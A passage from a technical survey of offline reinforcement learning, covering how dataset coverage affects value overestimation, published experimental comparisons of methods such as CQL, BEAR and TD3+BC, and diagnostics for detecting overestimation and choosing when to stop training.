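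In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to a random state in a large group A, the other to a random state in a large group B. Every state in group A leads to a final state s_A, and every state in group B leads to a final state s_B. In s_B, the recorded action earns a reward of 1. In s_A, one of two unrecorded actions earns 1, but the learner can't tell which. The agent should go to s_B, and the data cover that route well. But all the candidate functions give every state in both groups a value of 1, so the learner can't use them to tell which first action leads to s_B.

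The better first action also has a slightly higher average immediate reward, by an amount Δ. Detecting this difference takes about 1/Δ² samples. The learner can instead look for an intermediate state that appears in records of both the first and the second step, which takes roughly as many samples as the square root of the number of states. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method takes about a million samples. The value of 1 is correct for both groups, so the problem here is not overestimation. A similar result holds when the learner sees whole trajectories.

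The same paper identifies three conditions that make the decision manageable:

- the best action is better than the others by a clear margin
- the objective penalises departures from a reference policy
- the problem has what the paper calls a curved decision boundary, which is meant for continuous actions, where a clear margin is unrealistic.

Each still needs a condition that makes the values possible to estimate, such as Bellman completeness. With a reference policy, the required number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of return, compared with 1/ε⁴ in the best earlier result. The paper also gives the first analysis of conservative Q-learning (CQL) for value functions not stored in a table.

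### Counting the recorded actions

The effect of diversity is easiest to calculate for a single training target. Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, extend the model of Thrun and Schwartz, in which all actions in a state are equally good and the estimates have independent random errors. Beeson and colleagues let the errors be larger for unrecorded actions. The errors lie evenly between −b and b for recorded actions and between −kb and kb for the rest, with k above 1. The target is then too high by

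γ max( largest error of a recorded action, largest error of an unrecorded action )

Each action that moves from the unrecorded group to the recorded one has a narrower range of errors, so the expected maximum falls. When the state has both kinds of action, Beeson and colleagues estimate the average by simulation. For a state with four actions, b = 1 and γ = 0.9, their assumptions give these average overestimates:

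| Recorded actions | Unrecorded errors twice as large (k = 2) | Unrecorded errors ten times as large (k = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 0.99 | 4.79 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.87 | 3.83 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.72 | 2.48 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The expert's dataset corresponds to the top row. Even if unlimited expert records completely removed the error for the recorded action, the average overestimate would fall only from 4.79 to 4.78, because the other three errors would still range from −10 to 10. Recording each of the other actions often enough to bring its errors down to the smaller range would cut the average overestimate to 0.54.

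The model treats all recorded actions as equally well known, no matter how often they appear, and treats errors as independent, though real errors are not. So the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Whether a dataset records enough actions also depends on how many actions are possible. In a simulated running task with six joints, three settings per joint give 729 possible actions and six settings give 46,656. Beeson and colleagues trained DQN with a CQL penalty on 100,000 transitions in each case, and its normalised score fell from 79.7 with three settings to 32.3 with six.

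A second version estimated a value for each joint's setting and averaged these values, so it needed only 18 to 36 values per state. Its score fell much less, from 92.7 to 84.3. This approach makes better use of the same data. If three joints can each move up or down, a dataset containing only "all up" and "all down" covers two of the eight combinations but all six individual movements.

Beeson and colleagues also compared the Q-values with the discounted returns from rollouts, and the errors were consistently smaller for the second version. However, they reported absolute errors, which don't separate overestimates from underestimates. The networks also differed in more than coverage. Averaging works poorly when the parts of an action interact strongly, as some drugs do in a combined treatment.

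### From random to expert data at a fixed size

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues varied the behaviour policy while keeping the dataset size fixed, so size couldn't explain any difference in the results. On their 8 × 8 grid, each dataset had 2,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from fully random to optimal. They repeated the test on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset.

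The naive method, which takes the data at face value, did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from an optimal policy. Imitation showed the opposite pattern. A method with a pessimistic penalty did well on near-optimal data and improved somewhat on the behaviour policy when the data were more varied.

Freeway, one of the MinAtar games, was an exception. On partly random data, the naive method came close to the best possible return, while the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation. Pessimism can therefore prevent a method from taking advantage of good coverage. These experiments measured returns, so the role of overestimation is again an inference.

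A much larger comparison, by Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used six deterministic environments, including two MinAtar games. They collected data in five ways:

- a random policy
- an expert
- a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data
- an expert that acted randomly 20% of the time
- the whole training history of a DQN agent.

With five repetitions of each, this made 150 datasets. All the datasets for an environment were the same size, either 100,000 or 2 million transitions. The researchers trained nine algorithms five times on every dataset, for 6,750 runs.

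Two numbers describe each dataset. State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs, divided by the number in the training-history dataset of the same size. Trajectory quality is the average return of the recorded episodes, on a scale from the worst to the best policy. Expert data had the highest quality but low coverage, and random data had the reverse. The training histories balanced the two well.

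| Algorithms | Data on which they did well |
| --- | --- |
| DQN, QR-DQN and REM | high coverage |
| Behavioural cloning | high quality |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, CQL and critic-regularised regression | high coverage, high quality or moderate amounts of both |

The methods that needed diversity, DQN, QR-DQN and REM, have no mechanism to keep the policy near the data. Behaviour value estimation also tended to do better with high coverage, perhaps because its final policy can still choose an action that is missing from the data if its value is overestimated.

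The study reports returns but not Q-value errors, so it doesn't measure overestimation directly. It also scores each run by the best policy found at any point in training, so a run that did well early and then diverged could still score well. That probably makes unstable methods look better than they would in practice, where nobody can test the policy during training.

### Filling the gaps in a dataset

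Changing the behaviour policy alters both the actions and the states in the data. Santos and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage more cleanly by adding transitions to existing datasets until every state-action pair appeared at least once. They compared DQN and CQL on six small tasks, including gridworlds and balancing a pole on a cart. The behaviour policy acted randomly a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the best action.

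Without the added transitions, DQN did poorly when ε was low, even though its data came from nearly optimal behaviour. Its returns rose as ε increased, then fell on some tasks when the behaviour became too random. Full coverage improved DQN substantially on every task. CQL already did well on low-ε data, and full coverage did not help it much.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between policies, because the original transitions were still in the dataset. The environments were almost deterministic, so one record was enough to show what an action did. The difference between the two algorithms also fits the overestimation explanation. CQL already lowers the values of poorly recorded actions, so adding data on them helps it less.

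For DQN, Santos and colleagues also measured errors in the Q-values. On one gridworld, three datasets that covered 87% to 100% of the state-action pairs gave average errors of 0.04 to 0.14, and all three led to the best possible return. The largest average error on any type of dataset was about 245,000, which suggests divergence. The measure does not show whether the Q-values were too high or too low.

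Lower error did not always come with higher return. On a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, even data with full coverage led to an average error of 1.98 and a normalised return of 0.94. Data with 68% coverage led to a larger error, 2.45, but a higher return, 0.97.

Both algorithms also did worse when the data came from behaviour far from optimal, even if every state-action pair appeared at least once. Santos and colleagues suggest that information about rewards spreads too slowly through rare transitions.

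They also constructed a four-state problem in which the outcome depends on the proportions of the data. In state s₁, action a₁ gives a reward of 100 and has a 1% chance of leading to s₂; otherwise the episode ends. Action a₂ gives −10 and leads to s₂. In s₂, a₁ gives −35 and a₂ gives 30, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The best policy is a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, for an average return of 100.3.

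The critic has to use the same weight, w, for two of the four values. It estimates a₁ in s₁ as w and a₁ in s₂ as 1.25w, so it can't fit both, and the more common transition has more influence on w. These are the estimates when a₁ in s₁ makes up 50% or 70% of the records of a₁:

| State and action | True value | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ in s₁ | 100.3 | 22.1 | 49.0 |
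| a₂ in s₁ | 20.0 | 20.0 | 51.3 |
| a₁ in s₂ | −35.0 | 27.6 | 61.3 |
| a₂ in s₂ | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

At 50%, two of the estimates are badly wrong but the policy is still optimal. At 70%, the critic overestimates a₁ in s₂ by 96. Bootstrapping carries that error back to s₁, where a₂ now looks better than a₁. The policy takes the wrong action in both states and earns −45. The data includes every action, so coverage alone can't prevent this kind of overestimation when the network is too limited to fit all the values.

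### One policy or a whole training history

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues trained offline agents on their full DQN training histories from 60 Atari games. The table compares these agents with the fully trained online agent, and a median score of 100% would match the online agent.

| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games on which it beat the online agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
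| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

The gap between the two versions of DQN shows that training details can matter a great deal even when the data are the same.

In the 2019 Atari benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues, a single behaviour policy generated each dataset. It acted randomly 20% of the time in most episodes and almost never in the rest, or about 16% of the time overall. Even QR-DQN, the best of the standard algorithms, generally did worse than the behaviour policy did with its random actions included. The strongest method, a version of batch-constrained Q-learning that ignores actions the behaviour policy was unlikely to take, mostly just matched that policy without its random actions.

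The benchmark also tracked average Q-values. The best-performing methods had stable values, and drops in score coincided with diverging values. However, the values of one method, KL-control, diverged downwards, so a drop in score alone doesn't prove overestimation.

Offline agents also did well on the first tenth of each training history, which has half as many transitions as a benchmark dataset. Size therefore can't explain the contrast between the two studies. Diversity probably does, though the studies also differed in training length and in the strength of the policies the offline agents had to beat.

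A training history may be especially useful because the agent tried actions it had overrated, so the data contains many plausible mistakes and their consequences. The benchmark policy made random mistakes, but the actions it favored never changed.

### The cost of diversity

Random behaviour tries every action but may never reach the states that matter. In a version of Park and colleagues' combination lock with 20 states in a row, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. A random policy gets through without a mistake about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). A dataset of a million attempts therefore has only about a 61% chance of including at least one success, even though it contains hundreds of thousands of records of each action in the first state.

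When a dataset's size is fixed, adding random data means removing other data. Beeson and colleagues collected datasets of 1 million transitions for a simulated dog with 38 controls. On a mixture of medium and expert data, CQL applied to each control scored 84.8. On a mixture of 45% random, 45% medium and 10% expert data, the same method with the same settings scored 43.4. The added variety did not make up for the lost expert data, at least for a method that already guards against overestimation.

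Diverse data is a more obvious problem for imitation. Agarwal and colleagues found that behavioural cloning performed poorly on the DQN training histories, because it copies the agent's early mistakes along with its later successes.

### When random data work best

Random data can be the best choice for some problems. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) studied job-shop scheduling, where a factory must assign the operations of many jobs to machines so that all the jobs finish as early as possible. Their algorithm combines an actor and a critic with the CQL penalty. They trained it on schedules generated by simple dispatching rules, by a genetic algorithm that improves schedules through trial and selection, by both, or by random choices.

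The table gives results for the flexible version of the problem, in which an operation can run on more than one machine. The gap is how much longer a schedule takes than the best reference schedule. Coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in a dataset relative to the number in the data from dispatching rules.

| Source of data | Schedules per problem | Coverage | Gap of the source | Gap of the trained policy |
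| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.0 | 14.13% | 12.34% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 6.74% | 13.06% |
| Both | 216 | 3.96 | 6.74% | 11.31% |
| Random | 100 | 7.70 | 28.16% | 10.68% |

The policy trained on random schedules did best, although those schedules were by far the worst. It beat the policy trained on genetic-algorithm data, which had twice as many schedules but less than half the coverage, so size does not explain its advantage. Across these and some other datasets, higher coverage went with a smaller gap (rank correlation −0.946), while the average quality of the schedules had no significant correlation with the result.

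The advantage was modest compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points for random data and 2.10 for the genetic-algorithm data. In a smaller test on fewer types of problem, the gaps were 11.61% for random data and 11.92% to 11.94% for the others, too close to show which data was better.

van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the result to two features of scheduling. Every complete schedule has the same number of steps, so a random policy gets as far as an expert does. Each step also has an informative reward, the negative of the amount by which it lengthens the schedule. These rewards add up to exactly the quantity that the policy should minimise. A random schedule can therefore contain good steps, and the critic can recognise them even if the schedule as a whole is poor.

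The researchers tested this explanation by removing each feature:

| Change to the data | Gap with random data | Best gap with other data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.61% | 11.92% |
| Each step has a 10% chance of ending the recorded schedule | 39.11% | 27.41% |
| Every negative reward becomes −1 | 20.48% | 17.60% |
| The only reward comes at the end | 13.74% | 12.87% |

Random data lost their small advantage in every case. The largest loss came from ending schedules early, which hides the later states much as an early "game over" does in Atari. The differences in the two reward tests were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that complete schedules matter is stronger than the evidence that informative rewards do.

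Better coverage helped in the scheduling study, but Santos and colleagues found that CQL gained little from it. Their comparison started with nearly optimal data, which a cautious method can mostly imitate. None of the scheduling datasets contained optimal behaviour, so the policy had to combine good steps from many schedules, and broad coverage gave it more to choose from. Better coverage may therefore have helped there by supplying good actions as well as by reducing overestimates. Van Remmerden and colleagues compared schedule lengths, not errors in the Q-values, so their results can't separate the two effects.

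## How can the failure be recognised when rollouts return low reward?

When overestimation ruins a policy, the critic's average prediction typically keeps rising during training while the return in rollouts stays flat or falls. The return may improve at first, probably because the actor takes time to shift toward the actions where the critic's errors are largest. In the 2019 Hopper experiment, for instance, the offline DDPG agent trained on expert data failed to learn while its value estimates diverged.

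Rising predictions alone aren't a bad sign, because a new critic's estimates are usually near zero and have to rise in any task with positive rewards. If the average prediction goes from 0 to 80 while the discounted return goes from 5 to 75, training is going well. If the prediction then reaches 400 while the return drops to 20, the policy is probably exploiting the critic's errors.

### Comparing predictions with returns

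Measuring overestimation directly requires rollouts. At each step t, the researcher records the critic's prediction Q(sₜ, aₜ) for the action the policy takes, then calculates Gₜ, the discounted return from that step onwards. The overestimate is the prediction minus Gₜ. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls after five steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The predictions below are invented.

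| Step | Prediction | Discounted return that followed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.10 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 3.44 | 5.56 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 2.71 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 1.90 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The average overestimate is 5.53, whereas subtracting the undiscounted return of 5 from the first prediction would give only 4.2. If the environment or the policy is random, returns vary between episodes, so the comparison needs an average over many episodes.

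A time limit can make a correct critic appear to overestimate. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls, γ = 0.99, and the simulator stops after 200 steps. A critic that ignores the time limit correctly predicts 100 at every step, but the discounted sum of the recorded rewards is only 86.6 from the first step and 9.6 from ten steps before the end.

The choice of starting states also matters, because a critic can be accurate for states in the dataset and badly wrong for random ones. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) estimates true Q-values with ten simulations of the trained policy, starting either from dataset states or from random ones. On a real robot, it is often impossible to start from an arbitrary state.

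The comparison also assumes that the critic estimates the value of the policy being run, as it does in DDPG and SAC. A critic that estimates the value of the best policy can be correct and still predict a higher return than a badly trained actor achieves.

### Published comparisons

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and actual discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. It tested CQL, BEAR (an earlier method that keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones) and ensembles of 2 to 20 critics that use the lowest estimate. The table gives the predicted return minus the actual return.

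| Dataset | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.20 | 65.93 | 3.71 million | 320,000 | 24,050 |
| hopper-mixed (later called medium-replay) | −10.93 | 1,399.46 | 15 million | 8,920 | 2,470 |
| hopper-medium | −7.48 | 4.32 | 26 trillion | 1.12 trillion | 885,000 |

With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 15 million equals an extra reward of 150,000 at every step. Values that large are a sign of divergence. Larger ensembles generally reduced the error, but even the lowest of 20 estimates was far too high. BEAR's error was small on one dataset and large on another, so keeping actions near the data did not reliably prevent overestimation.

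CQL's predictions were too low on all three datasets. A simpler version of CQL, which lowers the values of the policy's actions without raising those of recorded actions, underestimated by 23 to 157. CQL's guarantee covers only the policy's average value in each state, so its estimate for an individual action can still be too high.

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) also found underestimates in a later comparison of CQL and CBOP, a new method that uses a learned model of the environment. The researchers sampled states from the Hopper datasets and ran each policy from those states to the end of the episode.

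| Dataset | CQL, average difference | CBOP, average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | −61.84 | −55.83 |
| hopper-medium-replay | −142.89 | −172.45 |
| hopper-medium-expert | −79.67 | −114.39 |

Even the largest difference was negative for both CQL and CBOP. CQL's underestimates were roughly 2 to 13 times as large as in the 2020 paper, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the implementation or the version of the data. On medium-replay and medium-expert, CBOP's values were further below the true ones than CQL's, but its policies earned much higher returns. So the accuracy of the average value is a poor guide to policy quality. Subtracting 100 from every Q-value would make the critic far less accurate without changing which action has the highest value.

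### Checks that need no rollouts

If no reward exceeds r_max, no discounted return can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so any value estimate above that limit must be wrong. This check takes almost no work but catches only extreme errors. For the walking robot, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and none of the predicted values exceeds it, even though the true values are less than half as high as predicted. Knowledge of the task can lower the limit. The formula gives 100 for the robot that earns a reward of 10 on reaching its dock, but its return cannot exceed 10 because it earns that reward only once.

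A widening gap between the Q-values of the policy's actions and those of recorded actions is an earlier warning. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tracked a similar gap, using the highest Q-value among randomly sampled actions instead of the Q-value of the policy's action. On hopper-expert, BEAR's gap was positive and kept growing, and its return eventually collapsed. On the more varied hopper-medium data, the gap was smaller, and the return fluctuated without collapsing. A positive gap can also mean that the policy's actions really are better than the recorded ones. The check is less useful for CQL, because its training objective directly reduces the gap.

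Another option is to train several critics from different starting weights and compare their value estimates. If the estimates for an action vary widely, the data don't determine its value. Similar estimates are weaker evidence that the value is accurate, because all the critics in a large ensemble can overestimate it at once, as the 20-critic results in the table above show.

An action's distance from the data is another sign of the failure. If an action is far from every action recorded in similar states, its value estimate is unreliable, though not necessarily too high. The result depends on how distance is defined, which is difficult for camera images because a small change in lighting can alter every pixel. When there are only a few discrete actions, the action's probability under the behaviour policy is a more natural measure.

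Training loss can be a poor substitute for these checks. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites several studies showing that the Bellman error can be a poor proxy for the true value error, especially on incomplete offline data. The eigenvalue measure of Yue and colleagues predicts divergence but not stable overestimation.

Some researchers compare the critic's prediction for the start of an episode with the return in the logs. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) did this for a robot that plays games with people, where the logged return averaged −1.36. Neural fitted Q-iteration, an older method without pessimism, overestimated severely and gave very different values from run to run, while CQL came closest to the logged figure. The prediction need not match the logged return exactly, because that return belongs to the behaviour policy, and a policy that improves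 on it should have a higher value.

All of these checks share a limitation: without rollouts, they can examine only recorded states, and the policy may go elsewhere.

### When to stop training

In supervised learning, people stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise. In offline reinforcement learning, what matters is the policy's return, which can't be measured from held-out transitions. Off-policy evaluation methods try to estimate the return from the dataset, but *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) cites two empirical studies in which none of these methods was reliable across tasks. The methods also have their own settings to tune. The difficulty remains in recent robotics work. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) notes that when rewards are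 rare, averages of observed returns are noisy with few samples, and bootstrapped estimates do not easily carry information about success back through a long task.

The 2021 workflow instead uses signs from the training run to decide when to stop and what to change. It is designed mainly for CQL, where falling Q-values are the sign of overfitting. CQL lowers the values of high-scoring actions and raises those of recorded ones. After many updates on a small dataset, the values of the policy's actions can become extremely low, and bootstrapping then pulls down the values of recorded actions too. Since the recorded actions still have the highest values in their states, the policy drifts back towards copying the behaviour policy, and its return drops. The workflow therefore recommends the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) at which the average Q-value of recorded actions peaks.

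Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on 50, 100, 500 and 10,000 trajectories of a simulated pick-and-place task. With few trajectories, the Q-values rose and then fell during training, and the checkpoint at the peak had nearly the best return of the run. Falling Q-values can therefore be a sign of too little data in a pessimistic method such as CQL, although too little data tends to inflate Q-values in an ordinary method.

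They repeated the test on a real WidowX robot arm with 200 trajectories from a noisy script that succeeded 35% of the time. The Q-values peaked just before epoch 50. The table gives the number of successes in nine trials. The last column is for CQL with a regulariser that limits how much information the critic's internal representation can hold.

| Checkpoint (epoch) | Standard CQL | With the regulariser |
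| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 75 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 |
| 200 | 2 | 7 |

With nine trials per checkpoint, the difference between 7 and 4 successes could easily be chance, but the drop to 2 is harder to attribute to chance. Without the regulariser, training for longer as a precaution would have produced a much worse policy.

Standard CQL had the opposite problem, underfitting, when trained on two Sawyer robot arm tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer. With 100 trajectories per task, it failed all 12 trials of each. Its Q-values did not fall during training, but the Bellman error and the CQL penalty term both stayed high. A high penalty term means that actions outside the data still have high Q-values compared with recorded ones, a sign of overestimation. With a larger policy network, both quantities fell, and the robot succeeded in 9 of 12 trials with the lid and 8 of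 12 with the drawer.

The workflow multiplies the Bellman error by the length of the task to judge whether the error is too high. In simulations with ten or more types of object, the Bellman error was between 1 and 2 and the task lasted 30 steps, which suggests a value error of 30 to 60. That is at least as large as the greatest possible difference between two policies' values, which was 30 because rewards were 0 or 1. These rules are heuristics, and Kumar and colleagues validated them only for CQL and one other method, BRAC.

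### Other causes of low return

A low return can have at least five causes, and several of them may occur together.

| Cause | Predictions compared with returns | Further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimated actions | Too high at visited states | Keep the policy closer to the data and see whether the return rises |
| Values too low | Too low, especially for good actions outside the data | Reduce the pessimism |
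| Poorly trained actor | Sound, if measured for the policy the critic is meant to value | Train a new actor from the same critic |
| Unfamiliar states | Accurate at recorded states, wrong at visited ones | Add data from the visited states |
| Poor dataset | May be accurate | Look at the best recorded episodes and compare several methods |

Value estimates that are too low do harm when they keep the policy from choosing a better action. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat excessive pessimism as a weakness of earlier conservative methods. A small experiment in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* shows how narrow the useful range of penalty weights can be. The data came from policies of different quality, and the task was to finish a grid world in as few steps as possible. CQL did best with a penalty weight of 0.01,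 taking 13 steps. With a weight of 0.1 or 1, it settled on a 17-step route. With 0.001, it failed to learn and took 500 steps. Too much and too little pessimism both lowered the return, so the return alone would not show which way to adjust the weight.

A poor dataset tends to limit every method. In the 2020 CQL paper, six methods, including behavioural cloning, all scored between 9.5 and 12.0 on hopper-random. On hopper-expert, behavioural cloning scored 109.0 and plain SAC 0.7. The expert data contained good behaviour, so the low score was due to SAC. Similar scores from different methods suggest that the data are the limit, but a better method may still score higher.

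### Is the critic the main bottleneck?

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested the actor separately by training different actors from the same critic. It also varied the amount of data for the critic and the actor independently, in 15,488 runs across eight environments.

One type of actor used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. The other, DDPG+BC, adjusted its actions to raise the critic's score, with an added imitation term. DDPG+BC did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with varied exploratory data, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99. Both actors used the same critic, so differences in the critic can't explain this gap.

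AWR is also vulnerable to small datasets. Its weights grow exponentially with the estimated advantage, so a few transitions can dominate training. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². On a maze dataset reduced to 100,000 transitions, AWR with strong weighting overfitted badly. Low returns on small datasets can therefore come from the actor, even when the critic's values are reasonable.

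To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues also took policies trained offline with IQL on six D4RL tasks and continued training them online. Throughout, they measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data and the states the policy itself visited. In many tasks, only the error in visited states fell as the return improved. The other two often stayed flat, which suggests that the policies had already learned what they could about states like those in the dataset.

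Park and colleagues also nudged each action during rollouts, without retraining, in the direction that raised the critic's score. This improved returns on many tasks. If the critic had badly overestimated values near those actions, the nudges should have lowered returns.

However, the study does not show that overestimation is rare, because its three ways of training a critic all avoid using unrecorded actions in the targets, which removes the main route by which DDPG and SAC critics diverge. The researchers also tuned each actor's settings separately for every combination of data sizes, which someone without rollouts could not do. The 2025 tests with up to a billion transitions, run later by several of the same researchers, give value learning a larger role in long tasks. The bottleneck probably depends on task length and how the critic is trained.

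### Passive learning and unfamiliar states

In 2021, Ostrovski and colleagues found that a passive agent can fail without large overestimates. They also tested whether a good starting point would prevent the failure. They froze a trained Atari agent, let it collect data, and trained a copy of it on those data. Although the copy started with the same weights as the frozen agent, its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

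The collapse also occurred when Ostrovski and colleagues removed maximisation from the targets, and even when they removed bootstrapping by training the copy to predict observed returns. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. The copy's predictions were accurate for the actions the frozen agent usually took. For rare actions, the errors were large and occasionally positive, and choosing the highest-valued action turned those overestimates into bad decisions. A test on held-out data from the same agent would not have revealed the problem, since most of those data would contain the usual actions.

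*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the passive-learning test to DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. On 31 tasks, passive agents generally did worse than the active agents that collected their data. In one maze, locations on the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the dataset, compared with 54.5 for the route of a passive agent that had access to the full dataset from the start.

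Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a cycle in which a bad action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the model's predictions are worse and more bad actions follow. The model's errors were much larger in the passive agents' rollouts than in the active agents'. Passive agents still did worse, to varying degrees, when they had the active agent's model throughout training, so faulty models were not the whole cause. The study measured returns and model errors but not Q-values, so it can't show how much overestimation contributed.

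### When online training resumes

Online training lets the agent try overrated actions, but correcting their values can take several attempts. In the robot example, the estimate for moving south from the tile two steps from the dock was 14. Suppose this error has spread to the next tile south, where moving back north has an estimate of 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. Assume also that all other estimates are correct and that each new experience sets the estimate it updates equal to its target.

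The robot moves south, and the target is 0.9 × 12.6 = 11.34. This is lower than 14 but still higher than the 9 for moving east towards the dock. It moves north, then south again, and the estimate for south falls to 9.19 and then to 7.44. The robot goes east only after six wasted moves, three in each direction, so its discounted return is 4.78 instead of 9. If every estimate on the second tile had been correct from the start, one move south would have been enough.

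A small amount of online data can have a large effect. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, an agent that chose when to gather new experience matched the active agent after collecting online data equal to 6% of its offline dataset.

Returns can fall sharply during online training before they recover. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) explain that online training can take the policy into states and actions that the offline data cover poorly, where the critic's errors influence the actor before new data correct them. In two environments, they collected increasingly large datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when a dataset was large enough for offline training to find an optimal policy, online training quickly ruined that policy.

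Their preferred explanation concerns the network weights. They took a policy's weights from before and after online training with SAC, mixed them in different proportions, and measured the return of each mixture. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, every existing offline method they tested produced mixtures with lower returns than either original policy. On a Hopper dataset, most methods showed no such dip, and the returns of those same methods did not drop when online training began.

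These results concern returns, and either inflated Q-values or excessive pessimism could cause returns to drop at the start of online training. If the critic undervalues good recorded actions, the agent may come to prefer an ordinary action it tries online once its estimate of that action becomes accurate. Comparing the critic's predictions with discounted returns just before the switch to online training would distinguish the two cases.

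## Which remedies reduce the overestimates, and do they still work with little data?

Remedies for overestimation restrict which actions the actor may choose, limit the critic's estimates, restrict which actions appear in the targets, or change how the network extrapolates. Most published methods use the first three approaches, as de Lara and Shkurti observe, and many combine several. Each approach can work on some tasks when data are plentiful. When data are very scarce, constraints on the actor and penalties on the critic have often failed on their own, while changes to the network or the targets have worked better.

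### Keeping the actor close to the recorded actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning trains an extra network to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. The policy draws several candidates from this network, adjusts each one slightly to raise its Q-value, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The targets are computed the same way, so the maximum is taken only over actions similar to the recorded ones.

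BEAR (Kumar et al., 2019) uses support matching, which lets the learned policy take any action that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often, in any proportion. If the behaviour policy moves north 95% of the time and east 5% of the time, BEAR should allow a policy that always goes east. A constraint on the proportions would penalise that policy heavily. But BEAR has to infer the allowed actions from samples, and with only 20 records of a state, there is a 36% chance that none of them shows a move east.

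TD3+BC, which dates from 2021, is simpler. It adds a behavioural-cloning term to the actor's loss, which Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, write as

loss = −α Q(s, μ(s)) / C + (μ(s) − a)²

Here μ(s) is the action the actor chooses, a is the recorded action, and C scales the Q-values to a standard size. With several joints, the squared distance is averaged over them. A larger α gives the critic more influence.

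In the earlier example with a single force, the recorded actions averaged 0.1. The critic's line, 7 + 2.4a, kept rising, while the true value peaked at 0.25. If C is 7.24, the critic's estimate at 0.1, the actor settles on these actions:

| α | Action | Critic's estimate | True Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 7.24 | 7.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 7.28 | 7.36 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 7.64 | 7.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 8.23 | 6.94 |
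| 10 | 1.00 | 9.40 | 3.00 |

With α = 1, the action is almost ideal. With α = 2.5, the policy does worse than plain copying, and with α = 10, its action reaches the force limit. The critic's estimate rises in every row, so it doesn't indicate which α is best.

### Lowering the critic's estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actor free and adds a penalty to the critic's loss. In its most common form, the penalty is

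α ( log Σ exp Q(s, a') − Q(s, a) )

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all actions a' in the recorded state. The log of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty mainly lowers the highest estimates while raising the recorded action's.

In the earlier example, the estimates were 7.9 for the recorded action a₁, 4.5 for a₂ and 9.5 for a₃. If the estimates are stored in a table, one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty lowers a₃ to 8.67, raises a₁ to 8.73 and barely changes a₂, so the recorded action now ranks first. The new a₁ estimate is above its true value of 8, but the ordinary training targets pull it back down.

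SAC-N, from 2021, obtains lower estimates by training N critics from different starting weights. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its target, which without SAC's bonus for randomness is

y = r + γ min Qᵢ(s', a')

where the minimum runs over the critics. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum is on average 0.56σ below the mean for two critics, 1.54σ for ten and 3.04σ for 500. Strong pessimism therefore takes many critics. Relying on ensembles alone can require up to 500 of them on some datasets, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*.

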